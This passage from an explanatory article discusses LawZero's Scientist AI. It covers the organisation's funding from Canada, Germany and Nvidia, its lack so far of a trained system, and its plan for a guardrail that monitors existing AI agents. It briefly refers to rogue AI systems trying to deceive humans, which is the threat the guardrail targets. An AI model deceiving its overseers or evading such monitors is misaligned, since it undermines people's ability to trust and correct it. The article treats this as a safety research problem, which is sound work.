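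Companies might therefore prefer agents, and this may be the most serious practical objection. LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but it has not yet shown this with a working system. In late November 2026, its *Research* page listed only papers and no trained Scientist AI. LawZero now has the money for larger experiments. In September, Canada and Germany gave it 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, and in July LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing from the chipmaker Nvidia.

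That may not be enough. Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, and that training one will take resources on the scale of today's leading models, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. The design also rules out saving resources by starting from an existing language model, because that model would already have learned to imitate people.

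LawZero's answer to the competition is that Scientist AI doesn't have to replace agents. The Logic's *the small team in montreal trying to save the world from ai* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to the models they already have. Companies would find that much easier to adopt than a new kind of AI. But the safety theorem applies only to a Predictor trained from the beginning with LawZero's method. If the first guardrail is an adapted language model, it may still work well, but people will have to judge its honesty by testing it, as they do with any other model.
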